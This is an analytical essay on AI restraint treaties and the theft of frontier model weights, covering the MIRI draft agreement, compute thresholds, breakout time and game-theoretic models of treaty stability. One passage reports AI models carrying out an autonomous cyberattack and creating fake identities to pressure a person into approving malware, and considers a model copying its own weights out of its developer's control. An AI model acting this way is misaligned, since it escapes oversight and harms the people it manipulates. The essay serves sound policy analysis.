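# How AI restraint agreements should respond when frontier weights are stolen

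## Restraint agreements and the theft of model weights

An AI restraint agreement is a commitment among states or companies to stop, cap or slow the development of the most capable AI models. For example, two rival powers might agree that neither will train a model with more than a fixed amount of computation, and that each will let the other's inspectors into its data centres. A year later, a third state that never signed steals a copy of the best model that one of them already owns.

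Neither member has trained anything it promised not to train. The third state, which stole the weights, has presumably broken some laws, but it made no promise to hold back. The agreement has still lost part of its appeal, because each member held back on the understanding that nobody else would reach the frontier in the meantime, and the third state now has. The question is what the two members should do next if they don't want one theft to end the agreement. Very little has been written about exactly this case, so much of the reasoning has to rely on analogy and arithmetic.

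### Weights, and four ways to lose control of them

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and for most practical purposes they are the model. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), training adjusts hundreds of billions to trillions of these numbers. The model's behaviour comes from this process rather than from engineers writing it line by line. Training is expensive, but the resulting weights are cheap to store. At two bytes each, a trillion of them take up about two terabytes, which one ordinary hard drive can hold.

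Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model and train it further without the owner's permission. The theft may go unnoticed because the owner still has the original. Returning the stolen copy would not reliably undo the theft, because the thief could have kept another.

Theft is only one way for a model's abilities to reach an outsider. In distillation, someone puts many questions to a model, often through the ordinary paid service, and trains a second model on the answers. The second model picks up some of the first one's abilities while the weights stay on the owner's computers. Distillation requires a new training run, whereas a thief gets the result of the owner's training without doing any. This difference matters under a training cap because inspectors can count the computation a distiller uses if it is a member, and members can try to withhold computing power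 from it if it is not.

A developer may also publish its weights on purpose. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), China's president, Xi Jinping, has urged countries to use openly shared AI and has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS states. After an open release, anyone can get the model and the developer responsible is publicly known. If that developer is in a member state, the other members can complain to its government about the decision to release.

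The last possibility is that a model copies its own weights to computers outside its developer's control. Events in 2026 made this seem less remote. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, describe how OpenAI's models carried out an autonomous cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists further incidents, including a test in which an Anthropic model created fake identities to press a person into approving malware. But a model can do all of this while its weights stay where the developer put them, so such misbehaviour is different from both weights getting out and an outsider taking them. If a model did copy itself out, there would be no thief to punish until somebody found the copy and decided to keep it.

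### What the most detailed draft provides

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most complete text of a restraint agreement so far. MIRI is a research organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. An Executive Council would decide by consensus, and a technical body would track chips, approve training runs and update the limits.

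The limits are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps of a training run. The draft prohibits any run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 needs an advance report and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who must be on site. Runs below 10^22 need no permission. Post-training, meaning further training of a finished model, has a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP, which also applies to all training of models older than the agreement.

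Because inspectors can find chips more easily than software, the draft enforces these limits through hardware. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must be in a declared and monitored facility. Smaller sets may stay outside if their owners do not network them together. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the monitoring line and two years to reach the prohibition. At that rate, they would reach the post-training ceiling in roughly 73 days. A cluster of 100,000 would pass the prohibition in under three hours, which is why the plan starts with large sites. Scher and colleagues call all these figures best guesses that need further study.

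The cap applies to new training, so it does not remove existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were already above the 10^24 line. Scher and colleagues want people to keep using such models under supervision. The agreement would therefore stop the frontier from advancing but leave the frontier models stored as files in data centres.

Does the draft provide for the theft of one of those files? It does not. There is no provision on stolen weights in the fifteen articles, in the commentary that follows each of them, or in the four appendices. Several passages come near:

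- The commentary on Article IV deals with weights that their owners have openly released. It concedes that preventing people from using them is not feasible, and holds that preventing large modifications is.
- The main text grants that if a model could do catastrophic harm merely by running, controls would have to cover inference (the running of a finished model) as well as training. The framework concentrates on training, and controls on inference "would require more invasive measures".
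- Appendix B, a list of things governments could do today, recommends better security for AI projects to keep them from third parties, "including terrorists or rogue states". This is advice for the period before the agreement and creates no duty under it.
- Appendix D asks for physical security at monitored sites against unauthorised access and the diversion of chips. That would protect weights too, but only in passing.

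One article arguably increases the risk of theft by requiring members to give the technical body, on request, copies of models from monitored runs, including the final version. The body must "maintain robust security practices", and the models would be smaller than the best pre-cap models. But thieves would have one more place to steal from, and a theft from the body that oversees compliance would be especially awkward.

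Readers can only infer how the rest of the draft would apply to a thief. The draft presumes that unauthorised training beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence. A non-member that trained the stolen model past 10^23 FLOP would therefore probably meet the condition for the protective actions in Article XII, which can be used against non-members, but one that only ran the model probably would not.

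The gap is understandable. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft notes that software is considerably harder to monitor and regulate than nuclear weapons, which is why the whole design relies on controlling chips. Scher and colleagues also judged that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their inference to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. If that is right, a stolen copy of one of those models is a fairly small problem. But they also warn that monitoring inference gets harder the further capabilities advance before an agreement takes effect. A treaty signed in 2027 or 2028 would freeze a much stronger set of models, so the missing provision would matter more.

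### Restraint in late 2026

Existing measures fall far short of such a treaty. In August 2026 Hiscott and Hendrycks reported on an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that called for control over the pace of AI development. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, took up the theme in September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Later that month several AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord. The letter and the essay are not binding, and a company can leave the accord as soon as it becomes inconvenient, as it may well after a theft.

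The main development between governments is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the United States and China. The White House announced in September that it would take place by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so the dialogue is less ambitious than its name suggests. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans in a speech on 10 November, which The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) covers. The two sides expect to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and they have agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. An obvious use for that channel would be reporting a theft of frontier weights, if the victim were willing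 to admit to it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that Bessent said AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, reports in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) that the two leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for managing AI safety. That claim is broader than Bessent's and deserves caution until one of the governments spells it out. On the same day, Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders in a speech quoted by The Daily Jagran that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation"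 of AI. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and another meeting is expected in Miami in December.

None of these steps limits how much computation anybody may use to train a model. The two powers with a cap remain hypothetical.

### How likely a theft is

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, provides the usual scale for measuring a developer's security. It defines five levels by the strongest attacker that the developer could probably stop. At SL1 this is an amateur, at SL2 a professional making a moderate, opportunistic effort, and at SL3 a criminal syndicate or an insider. A developer at SL4 could withstand most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions,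 which in practice means the stronger intelligence services. Only a developer at SL5 could plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the best of those institutions.

SL4 and SL5 are the relevant security levels when a third state steals the weights, because the thief is a government and the target is the best model of a power that has promised not to build a better one. Few targets seem more likely to be a government's top priority.

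Laboratories have not claimed to be secure against states that target them. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set a security standard meant to stop most attackers, but excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, which puts it short of SL4 on RAND's scale. OpenAI's difficulties seem to have been more basic. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people familiar with the matter who described years of internal warnings. Some staff argued that controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about the company's technology with relative ease. These are anonymous recollections, and they concern technical information broadly, not weights specifically. OpenAI replies that it is among the most targeted organisations in the world and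 invests heavily in security. It also appears to be catching up, since one of the sources said that in August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. That finding is about a year old and may no longer hold. One criminal case since then shows the kind of interest that laboratories attract. In October 2026 the US Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. A court filing quoted by The Indian Express also alleges that he searched internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. No court has tested the allegations, which concern conversations and travel plans and do not include taking weights.

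The lack of publicly confirmed thefts is weak evidence that thefts do not happen. A state that had copied a frontier model would want to keep it quiet, and a company that had one stolen might not know or might prefer not to say. The lack of confirmed cases is somewhat better evidence that members of an agreement could not count on hearing about a theft promptly.

The length of the agreement matters at least as much as how well the weights are secured. Scher and colleagues envision a halt that could last decades. If, for illustration, the chance of a successful theft were 5 percent a year and independent from one year to the next, the chance of at least one theft over twenty years would be about 64 percent. At 2 percent a year, it would be about a third. Nobody has a defensible estimate of the annual risk, but across most of the plausible range, a long agreement should plan for a theft.

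### Why an outsider's theft is not a member's breach

In the MIRI draft, each member promises not to conduct training above the limits and not to permit it within its jurisdiction. A member whose weights are copied by an outsider has broken neither promise. The draft's dispute procedure can lead to extra monitoring, the surrender of AI hardware or a call for sanctions against a member, but only after the Executive Council determines that there was a violation. Because the theft involves no such violation, the usual way of preserving a treaty, which is to identify the violator and make it comply or penalise it, does not apply. The article that best fits a theft is the one on withdrawal, which a member may invoke when "extraordinary events" jeopardise its supreme interests, but withdrawal is a poor default response if the agreement is meant to last.

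A member that reports a theft could still be in breach in two cases. Negotiators could include a duty to guard frontier weights, which would make careless custody a breach, but punishing victims would also teach them to conceal the next theft. A member might also arrange the transfer itself and report it as a theft, which would be ordinary cheating.

If the theft is genuine, the members have four broad responses. They can resume development together, raising the cap for all of them at once so that the outsider does not overtake them. They can impose sanctions on the thief, and on whoever supplies it with chips and computing services, so that the theft does the thief more harm than good. They can try to contain the stolen model by restricting where and at what scale anyone can run it, or to disable it by destroying the copies or the hardware they run on. Or they can accept the theft as a limited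 loss and keep the cap, judging that an outsider with one stolen model does them less harm than a renewed race would.

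## What an outsider gains from a stolen frontier model

How the members should respond depends on how much the thief has gained. A state that copies a frontier model's weights gets the model's current abilities and can modify the model freely. To build the next model, it would still need something like the organisation that built this one. Much of the disagreement about how bad a theft would be is about whether the stolen model could do enough of that organisation's work itself.

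### What comes with the weights, and what stays behind

*Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the lead author of RAND's study of weight security. Nevo says the weights combine several expensive inputs: computation, training data, and researchers' improvements to algorithms. Someone who steals them avoids spending at least hundreds of millions of dollars. Using them is cheap by comparison, usually less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one) at 2024 prices. The thief needs some people who understand machine learning and may have to work out the architecture (the layout of the network), because the weights don't always reveal it. Nevo regards both requirements as minor next to the cost of producing the weights.

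The thief also escapes the owner's safeguards. A company that sells access to a model can watch how customers use it and cut them off, but it can't watch a copy running on somebody else's chips. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and a thief can train those refusals away. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that an adversary could then redistribute the unrestricted version at scale, so one theft might leave many others with copies of the model.

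The developer keeps its chips, training data, training code and staff. The chips alone are a large advantage. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI was using computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers in the comparison, was using about 615,000. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research computation went to experiments and other research rather than to the final training runs that produced its models. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI's spending on research computation was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

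The developer's experiments helped make the weights good, but the weights contain no record of them. A thief gets a working model without learning which methods failed, or which of the successful ones would still work at a larger scale. Someone who only wants to use the model hardly needs that knowledge, but it matters a great deal for training a successor.

### How many chips it takes to run

A model with a trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights, fills about one terabyte at 8 bits (one byte) per parameter. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so 16 of them hold 1.28 terabytes. That is enough for the model, with 0.28 terabytes left for the working memory that each conversation requires.

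The MIRI draft's monitoring threshold of 16 H100s falls at almost exactly this point. Scher and colleagues apply the threshold to memory as well as computing power and set the memory limit at 1,280 gigabytes, so a cluster of 16 meets the threshold without exceeding it. Elsewhere the draft exempts only sets of fewer than 16, so a cautious owner might use 15, which would still hold the model. Scher and colleagues chose the number with training in mind, but 16 chips are enough to run a model that someone else has trained.

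Larger models would need more H100s, and developers often don't publish parameter counts. A model with seven trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits per parameter, would take 88 H100s. Storing it at 4 bits would halve that, probably with some loss of quality. Even one copy of a big enough model would therefore need a cluster above the monitoring threshold.

The line doesn't bind an outsider on its own territory, so what matters there is whether the members can find the chips. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 are probably also relatively easy. They say it is unclear how hard 1,000 chips would be to find, and expect that below 100 the search may become quite difficult. The table below applies those judgements to a trillion-parameter model that needs 16 H100s per copy. The costs use the draft's 2025 chip price. The power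 figures use Epoch AI's assumptions for the data centre that trained xAI's Grok 4, which come to about 1.7 kilowatts per chip at peak, including cooling and other equipment.

| Copies | H100s | Cost of chips | Peak power | Finding them if they share one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | $0.5 million | 27 kilowatts | Quite difficult |
| 100 | 1,600 | $50 million | 2.7 megawatts | Unclear |
| 1,000 | 16,000 | $500 million | 27 megawatts | Relatively easy |
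| 5,000 | 80,000 | $2.5 billion | 136 megawatts | Easy or nearly so |

Copies of a finished model can run at separate sites because they don't need any connection between them, whereas chips that train one large model together must exchange data constantly. A thief could spread a thousand copies over a thousand rooms, with each room drawing about as much power as twenty American homes. The thief would still have to obtain 16,000 chips, which is probably the harder part.

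The thief can also do more than the number of copies suggests, because one copy can handle many conversations at once. If each long conversation needed 10 gigabytes of working memory (an illustrative figure), the spare memory on 16 H100s would support 28 conversations. A hundred copies would then support 2,800 conversations, with about a thousandth of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

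A shortage of chips limits how many copies of a stolen model a thief can run, but does little to keep the thief from using it at all. The limit therefore offers more protection against some uses than others, since planning a biological attack might take only one copy, while running an economy on the model would take a great many.

### The training run that the thief skips

The largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The MIRI draft caps members' training runs at 10^24 FLOP, so an outsider that stole Grok 4 would get a model trained with about 500 times the compute it could lawfully use in a run as a member.

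Epoch AI estimates that the training run used 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, though it warns that this is significantly uncertain because it relies on vague public statements from xAI. A cluster of 16 H100s can run the model but could never have trained it. Supplying that many chip-hours would take the cluster roughly 1,750 years, or about 1,000 years under the draft's more optimistic assumptions about chip speed.

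The factor of 500 depends on both the model and the cap. Epoch AI puts Claude Opus 4 at about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, in an estimate it labels speculative, which would make the factor 150. The caps vary much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds four that specify numerical limits. One prohibits training above 10^25 FLOP, which would reduce the factor from 500 to 50. Two others prohibit training above 10^27 FLOP, so a member could lawfully train Grok 4 using half the permitted compute. Under those two, stealing the model would save the thief money and time but would not give it anything the rules deny to members.

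The two looser proposals also allow larger unmonitored clusters. They begin to regulate clusters at 10^17 and 10^18 operations per second, or roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s. Under the earlier assumptions, clusters of those sizes could run about 6 and 63 copies of the model.

Using 500 times as much computation doesn't make a model 500 times as capable. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability threefold each year. If that continued, and if the improvements worked equally well at every scale, a training run at the 10^24 cap would match Grok 4 after about 5.7 years. But the draft would prohibit most of the research behind the trend, so a member that obeyed both the cap and the research restrictions might never match the stolen model.

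### Why a stolen model keeps its value under a freeze

Rodriguez objected that the next generation of models will soon surpass a stolen one. Nevo accepted that this matters for competition between countries, but thought a theft might still put the attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. *AI Security Priorities* also warns that a theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage".

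For the closest rivals, "years" now looks too high. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. More recent figures compare closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download:

- Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.
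- The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.
- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months in hacking ability as of 16 October 2026, and about seven months in a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

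Both models that AISI names come from Chinese developers, so its result is the nearest thing here to a current measurement of the gap between the United States and China. But it covers only one kind of ability, and developers in either country may have better models that they haven't released.

If these figures are about right, a leading Chinese company that stole an American model in an open race would gain about four to seven months. By then it would probably have built an equally good model anyway, and the Americans would have a better one. A less advanced country would gain more. Scher and colleagues guess that the closest actor behind the United States and China would take a couple of years to catch up.

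A freeze stops this depreciation. If the members hold their frontier still, a copy stolen in the first year will still match their best model in the tenth. A freeze also makes slow attacks more worthwhile than they are now. If an operation needs three years to penetrate a laboratory, its original target will still be worth stealing, whereas in a race that model would have become obsolete long before.

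An outsider that steals a frontier model draws level with the members, but it may not be far ahead of everyone else. If the freeze left open-weight models four months behind closed ones, the outsider could download most of what it would otherwise have to steal. The theft would permanently give it the last four months of progress, a much smaller gain than the comparison with the training cap suggests. The gain would be larger if the members had never released their best models, or if the stolen model were especially good at something dangerous where open models lag further.

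Nevo's main concern was misuse, and the argument about depreciation is weaker there. A model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has built a better one. A race does give defenders stronger models, whereas under a freeze they would have to improve their defences with the models they already have.

### Breakout time

The members also have to ask how soon an outsider could get from the stolen model to what the agreement exists to prevent. This interval is usually called breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set its limits so that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb, giving other governments time to notice and react.

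For AI, breakout time depends on how far away the dangerous capability is and how fast progress towards it is. A pause that begins at a higher level of capability leaves less distance to cover, and progress may also be faster because better models can do more of the research.

The closer to a dangerous capability the members pause, the less time they have to respond to a theft, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the dangerous capability lies at 100 on some scale, and research advances 20 points a year up to level 80 and 40 points a year beyond it, as models take over more of the work. If the members pause at 60, anyone with their best model is 18 months from the dangerous capability. If they pause at 80, it is six months. Suppose an outsider 20 points behind the members then steals that model. The theft saves the outsider a year in both cases, but the members have 18 months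 to respond if they paused at 60 and only six if they paused at 80. Some of that time may pass before they discover the theft.

Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long it would take to get from the current frontier to superintelligence. They concede that their plan might let a determined country break out quickly because it leaves AI chips in existence. If the world instead dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them, they think rebuilding could take a decade or more.

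An outsider's breakout time also depends on its chips. A thief with few chips would advance more slowly than the members could from the same starting point, so it would need more than the six months in the example. The members could also lengthen breakout time by freezing at a lower level, which might mean deleting models they already have. Deletion would prevent those models from being stolen, but each member would have to believe that the others had really deleted theirs.

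### Improving on the stolen model

A thief that wants to get ahead of the frozen frontier can train the stolen model further, look for better algorithms, or use the model to do research. These approaches overlap in practice, and all of them use the same chips.

Further training looks like the quickest way to gain from a stolen model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. Such training can take much less compute than the original run. On the draft's assumptions about chip speed, 1,600 H100s would reach its post-training ceiling of 10^23 FLOP in about 18 hours, and ten times that in a week. Repeating the Grok 4 run from scratch on the same chips would take ten years.

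A modest cluster could therefore change a frontier model substantially even though it couldn't create one. It is less clear how much better the model would get, because good post-training also needs suitable data and people who know how to use it, and stealing the weights provides neither. A competent state could probably improve the model in a field it cared about, such as hacking. General progress beyond the members' best models would be much harder.

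A successor trained from scratch would need better algorithms. Suppose the thief wants to train, within a year on 1,600 H100s, a model that would take ten times Grok 4's computation with present methods. Those chips can perform about 5 × 10^25 operations in a year, so the thief needs methods a hundred times more efficient. If efficiency keeps tripling every year, as it has historically, finding them would take a little over four years. If the stolen model doubled the rate of discovery, it would take about two.

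The historical rate overstates how quickly the thief would progress, because it reflects the work of the whole field. Under the draft, most of that field would have stopped, so the thief would work largely alone. But progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

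How much an outsider gains depends heavily on whether a stolen model could speed up AI research, and there is some evidence that it could. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that some major technology companies claimed AI was writing a substantial fraction of their code. They also cited independent experts whose median dates for the automation of AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Models released since then can handle much longer tasks. Bengio and colleagues think progress could plausibly accelerate dramatically by 2030 if AI begins to speed up AI research, but could also plausibly slow or plateau.

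People outside the AI companies cannot easily tell how much AI assistance has contributed to recent progress. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, which could explain fast progress even if the models contributed little to the research.

The capability gaps between leading AI companies and their followers are weak evidence against a large effect. If access to the best models greatly accelerated research, the leaders' advantage should be growing. AISI instead found a narrower gap in 2026 than through most of 2025, at least in hacking. This is far from conclusive, because followers can pay to use the leaders' released models and can train on their outputs, so they may be getting much of the same acceleration.

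A thief would gain less from using the stolen model as an AI researcher than its owner does, even if the gain is large. OpenAI split its computation in 2025 roughly evenly between research and serving customers, so by the end of the year it had something like 870,000 H100-equivalents for research. A thief with 16,000 chips would have under 2 percent of that, and every copy of the model it ran as a researcher would take up chips it could otherwise use to test ideas.

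Small experiments would still be possible. If the thief with 1,600 chips used half of them to run 50 copies of the model, the other half could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP, the draft's monitoring threshold, about every three and a half hours. The thief could test many algorithmic ideas this way, although some that work at this size will fail in larger models.

A state with plenty of chips but few AI experts would probably benefit most from stealing a frontier model. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. A state that can't recruit them could use the stolen model in their place, and its progress would then depend mainly on how many chips it had.

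## Why members might abandon restraint after an outsider's theft

Members of a restraint agreement have reasons to break it even if nobody steals anything. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but a company or country that slows alone risks commercial and strategic defeat. An agreement addresses that risk by making each member's restraint conditional on the others'. This doesn't help with an outsider's theft, which can make restraint less valuable even if every member keeps its promise.

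A simple game helps show when that would end the agreement. Its payoffs are made up to illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates.

### A game between two members

Each year, two members separately choose whether to restrain or race. If both restrain, each gets R = 3. If both race, each gets P = 1. If only one races, it gets T = 5 and the other gets 0. Members care somewhat less about the future than the present, so each year's payoff counts for δ = 0.9 times as much as the previous year's, where δ is the discount factor.

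If the game lasted only one year, both members would race, because racing pays more whatever the other does. Over many years, a cheat also has to consider what it will lose later. Suppose that any cheating ends restraint for good. Permanent restraint is then worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 to each member. Cheating brings 5 in the first year and 1 in every later year, which is worth only 14. In general, restraint holds if

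δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.5

and at 0.9 it holds easily.

Now suppose that each year there is a chance p that an outsider steals a member's weights, and that the members treat the first theft as the end of the agreement. Future restraint is now less certain, so the threat of losing it deters less. The condition becomes

δ(1 − p) ≥ 0.5

Restraint holds if the chance of theft is below about 44 percent a year and fails if it is higher. The left side is 0.81 at a 10 percent chance and 0.45 at 50 percent.

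Above that point, a rule of quitting at the first theft weakens restraint even before a theft occurs. Each member would expect the agreement to end soon anyway, so it would see little to lose by cheating in the first year, and it would know that its partner was in the same position.

A 44 percent annual risk is far above the 2 to 5 percent used earlier as an illustration. At 5 percent the left side is 0.855, so the rule would not give patient members a reason to cheat. It would still make the agreement short-lived, because there is a 64 percent chance of a theft within twenty years, and a theft would end the agreement even if no member had cheated.

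### Suspending the agreement instead of ending it

The members could instead respond to each theft by racing for k years and then going back to restraint. Let W be the value of the agreement to a member over and above permanent racing:

W = (R − P) / (1 − δ(1 − p + pδ^k))

The numerator is the 2 points that restraint adds in a normal year. The term pδ^k accounts for the members resuming the agreement k years after a theft, and it is zero if the collapse is permanent. A member that cheats gets 5 once instead of the 1 it would get under permanent racing. It therefore gains 4, so restraint holds as long as W is at least 4.

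| Response to each theft | W at 5% annual risk | W at 10% | W at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suspension | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Suspension of 1 year | 19.1 | 18.3 | 13.8 |
| Suspension of 5 years | 16.9 | 14.6 | 7.0 |
| Suspension of 10 years | 15.5 | 12.6 | 5.1 |
| Permanent collapse | 13.8 | 10.5 | 3.6 |

If the risk of theft is 50 percent and a theft ends the agreement permanently, the agreement's value, W, is 3.6, which is too low to prevent cheating. If a theft only suspends the agreement for a year, W is 13.8. Even with a twenty-year suspension, W would be just high enough to prevent cheating. How members respond to a theft can matter as much as how often thefts happen, since the agreement is worth as much with a one-year suspension and a 50 percent risk of theft as with permanent collapse and a 5 percent risk.

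The top row of the table has the highest values because, in this version of the game, a theft does no harm by itself, so racing after one only makes members worse off. These results are a reason to prefer a short suspension to a long one, but not a reason to suspend at all. Members would have a reason to suspend only if they were unsure whether a member had cheated, or if the theft itself did damage.

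### What cartels do when they can't tell bad luck from cheating

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose firms agree to hold back production to keep prices high, but cannot see how much the others produce. They all see the market price, but a low price could mean either that someone has overproduced or that demand was weak. In the model, the firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all return to competitive production for a fixed time and then resume the cartel.

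The formula for W above is Green and Porter's, with a theft in place of a fall in the price. In the equilibrium they describe, no firm ever cheats, but price wars still break out because demand is sometimes weak. Every firm knows that this is the reason, but they fight anyway, because if the cartel ignored low prices, each firm could safely overproduce. Green and Porter thought that American rail freight in the 1880s fitted the model quite well. Estimates close to those for that industry imply about one ten-week price war a year.

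So an agreement can break down repeatedly and still be working as intended. This is encouraging for an AI agreement that suspends its limits after a theft, but the cartel's reason for price wars may not apply. If the members of an AI agreement can establish that an outsider stole the weights, they know that nobody cheated, and they don't need to race to deter each other from cheating.

If members can't establish that a theft was real, the suspension has to be long enough to deter a member that might pass off its own cheating as a theft. Suppose the suspension is the only penalty and the agreement resumes afterward. At a 5 percent annual risk of real thefts, the cheat would lose 3.6 from a one-year suspension, less than the 4 it gains by cheating. It would lose 5.0 from a two-year suspension, which would be enough to deter it. At a 50 percent annual risk, no suspension would be long enough,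 because the agreement itself would be worth too little.

Longer suspensions are therefore sometimes better, but later work on cartels qualifies this. The economist David Pearce, quoted in *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), explains that punishing severely, and only on strong evidence, is generally more efficient than punishing mildly for a wide range of bad signs, because the wide range is worse at separating good behaviour from bad. An outsider's theft is weak evidence of cheating, since honest members also have weights to steal. If the members want a severe penalty, they should attach it to signs that a member helped the thief.

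Green and Porter also assume a stable industry, which AI development is not. Firms return to the same market after a price war, but after a suspension the members would have better models than before and be closer to whatever the agreement was meant to prevent. The table omits this change, so it understates the harm of suspensions.

### Whether the members would carry out their threats

In the game, the threat of racing for ever prevents open cheating. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, has long examined whether states would carry out such threats. No outside authority can enforce a treaty between states, so the parties have to enforce it themselves. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, points out that punishing a violator usually hurts the countries that do the punishing. The larger the punishment, the more it hurts them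 and the less believable the threat becomes.

If one member cheats and both then race permanently, each would get 1 a year forever. A new agreement would give each of them 3, so they would have good reason to negotiate one. But a member that expected this would have less to fear from cheating. The standard results on repeated games, called folk theorems, show that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation, but Barrett objects that they assume the parties can't renegotiate. If they can, full cooperation may be impossible with three or more players. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, finds that three countries can be too many for some problems, while for others even 200 count as a small number.

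The same argument makes permanent collapse after a theft less likely, because the members would still gain 2 points a year from restoring restraint and neither would have a betrayal to resent. But they would want to forgive thefts while refusing to forgive cheating, and Barrett argues that refusing to forgive is hard.

A punishment that stays inside the agreement may be more credible. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives the example of the tariffs that the United States put on steel imports in 2002. The World Trade Organization ruled against them, and its rules allowed the European Union to retaliate with its own tariffs. The EU chose politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus fruit. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the retaliation was due to start, and neither side considered leaving the organisation. An AI agreement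 has no obvious equivalent of such a tariff, because the most natural retaliation for extra training is more training. Negotiators who wanted a similarly limited penalty would have to look outside AI.

### When the theft makes restraint worth less

An outsider with a frontier model makes restraint less attractive, for the reasons and to the extent described in the previous section. So far the game has included only the damage caused by the members' response to a theft, but it can represent this effect by lowering R after the theft.

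If T and P stay the same and no more thefts follow, a member that keeps the agreement gets R every year, which is worth R/(1 − 0.9), or 10R, in total. Cheating is still worth 14, so members keep the agreement as long as R is at least 1.4. A theft that leaves R at or above that level is a "bounded loss." Restraint was originally worth 2 points more than racing, so a theft could destroy up to 1.6 of those points, or 80 percent of the benefit, without making it rational to leave.

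The theft might also change the other payoffs. The general condition is

R ≥ 0.1T + 0.9P

so a change in P matters nine times as much as an equal change in T. If the members thought that racing would let them pull away from the thief, raising P from 1 to 1.5, they would need R to be at least 1.85. If they thought that a three-way race would be more dangerous than the old one, lowering P to 0.5, then 0.95 would do. An argument over whether to keep the agreement after a theft should therefore spend most of its time on how a renewed race would go, and less on how much the thief has gained.

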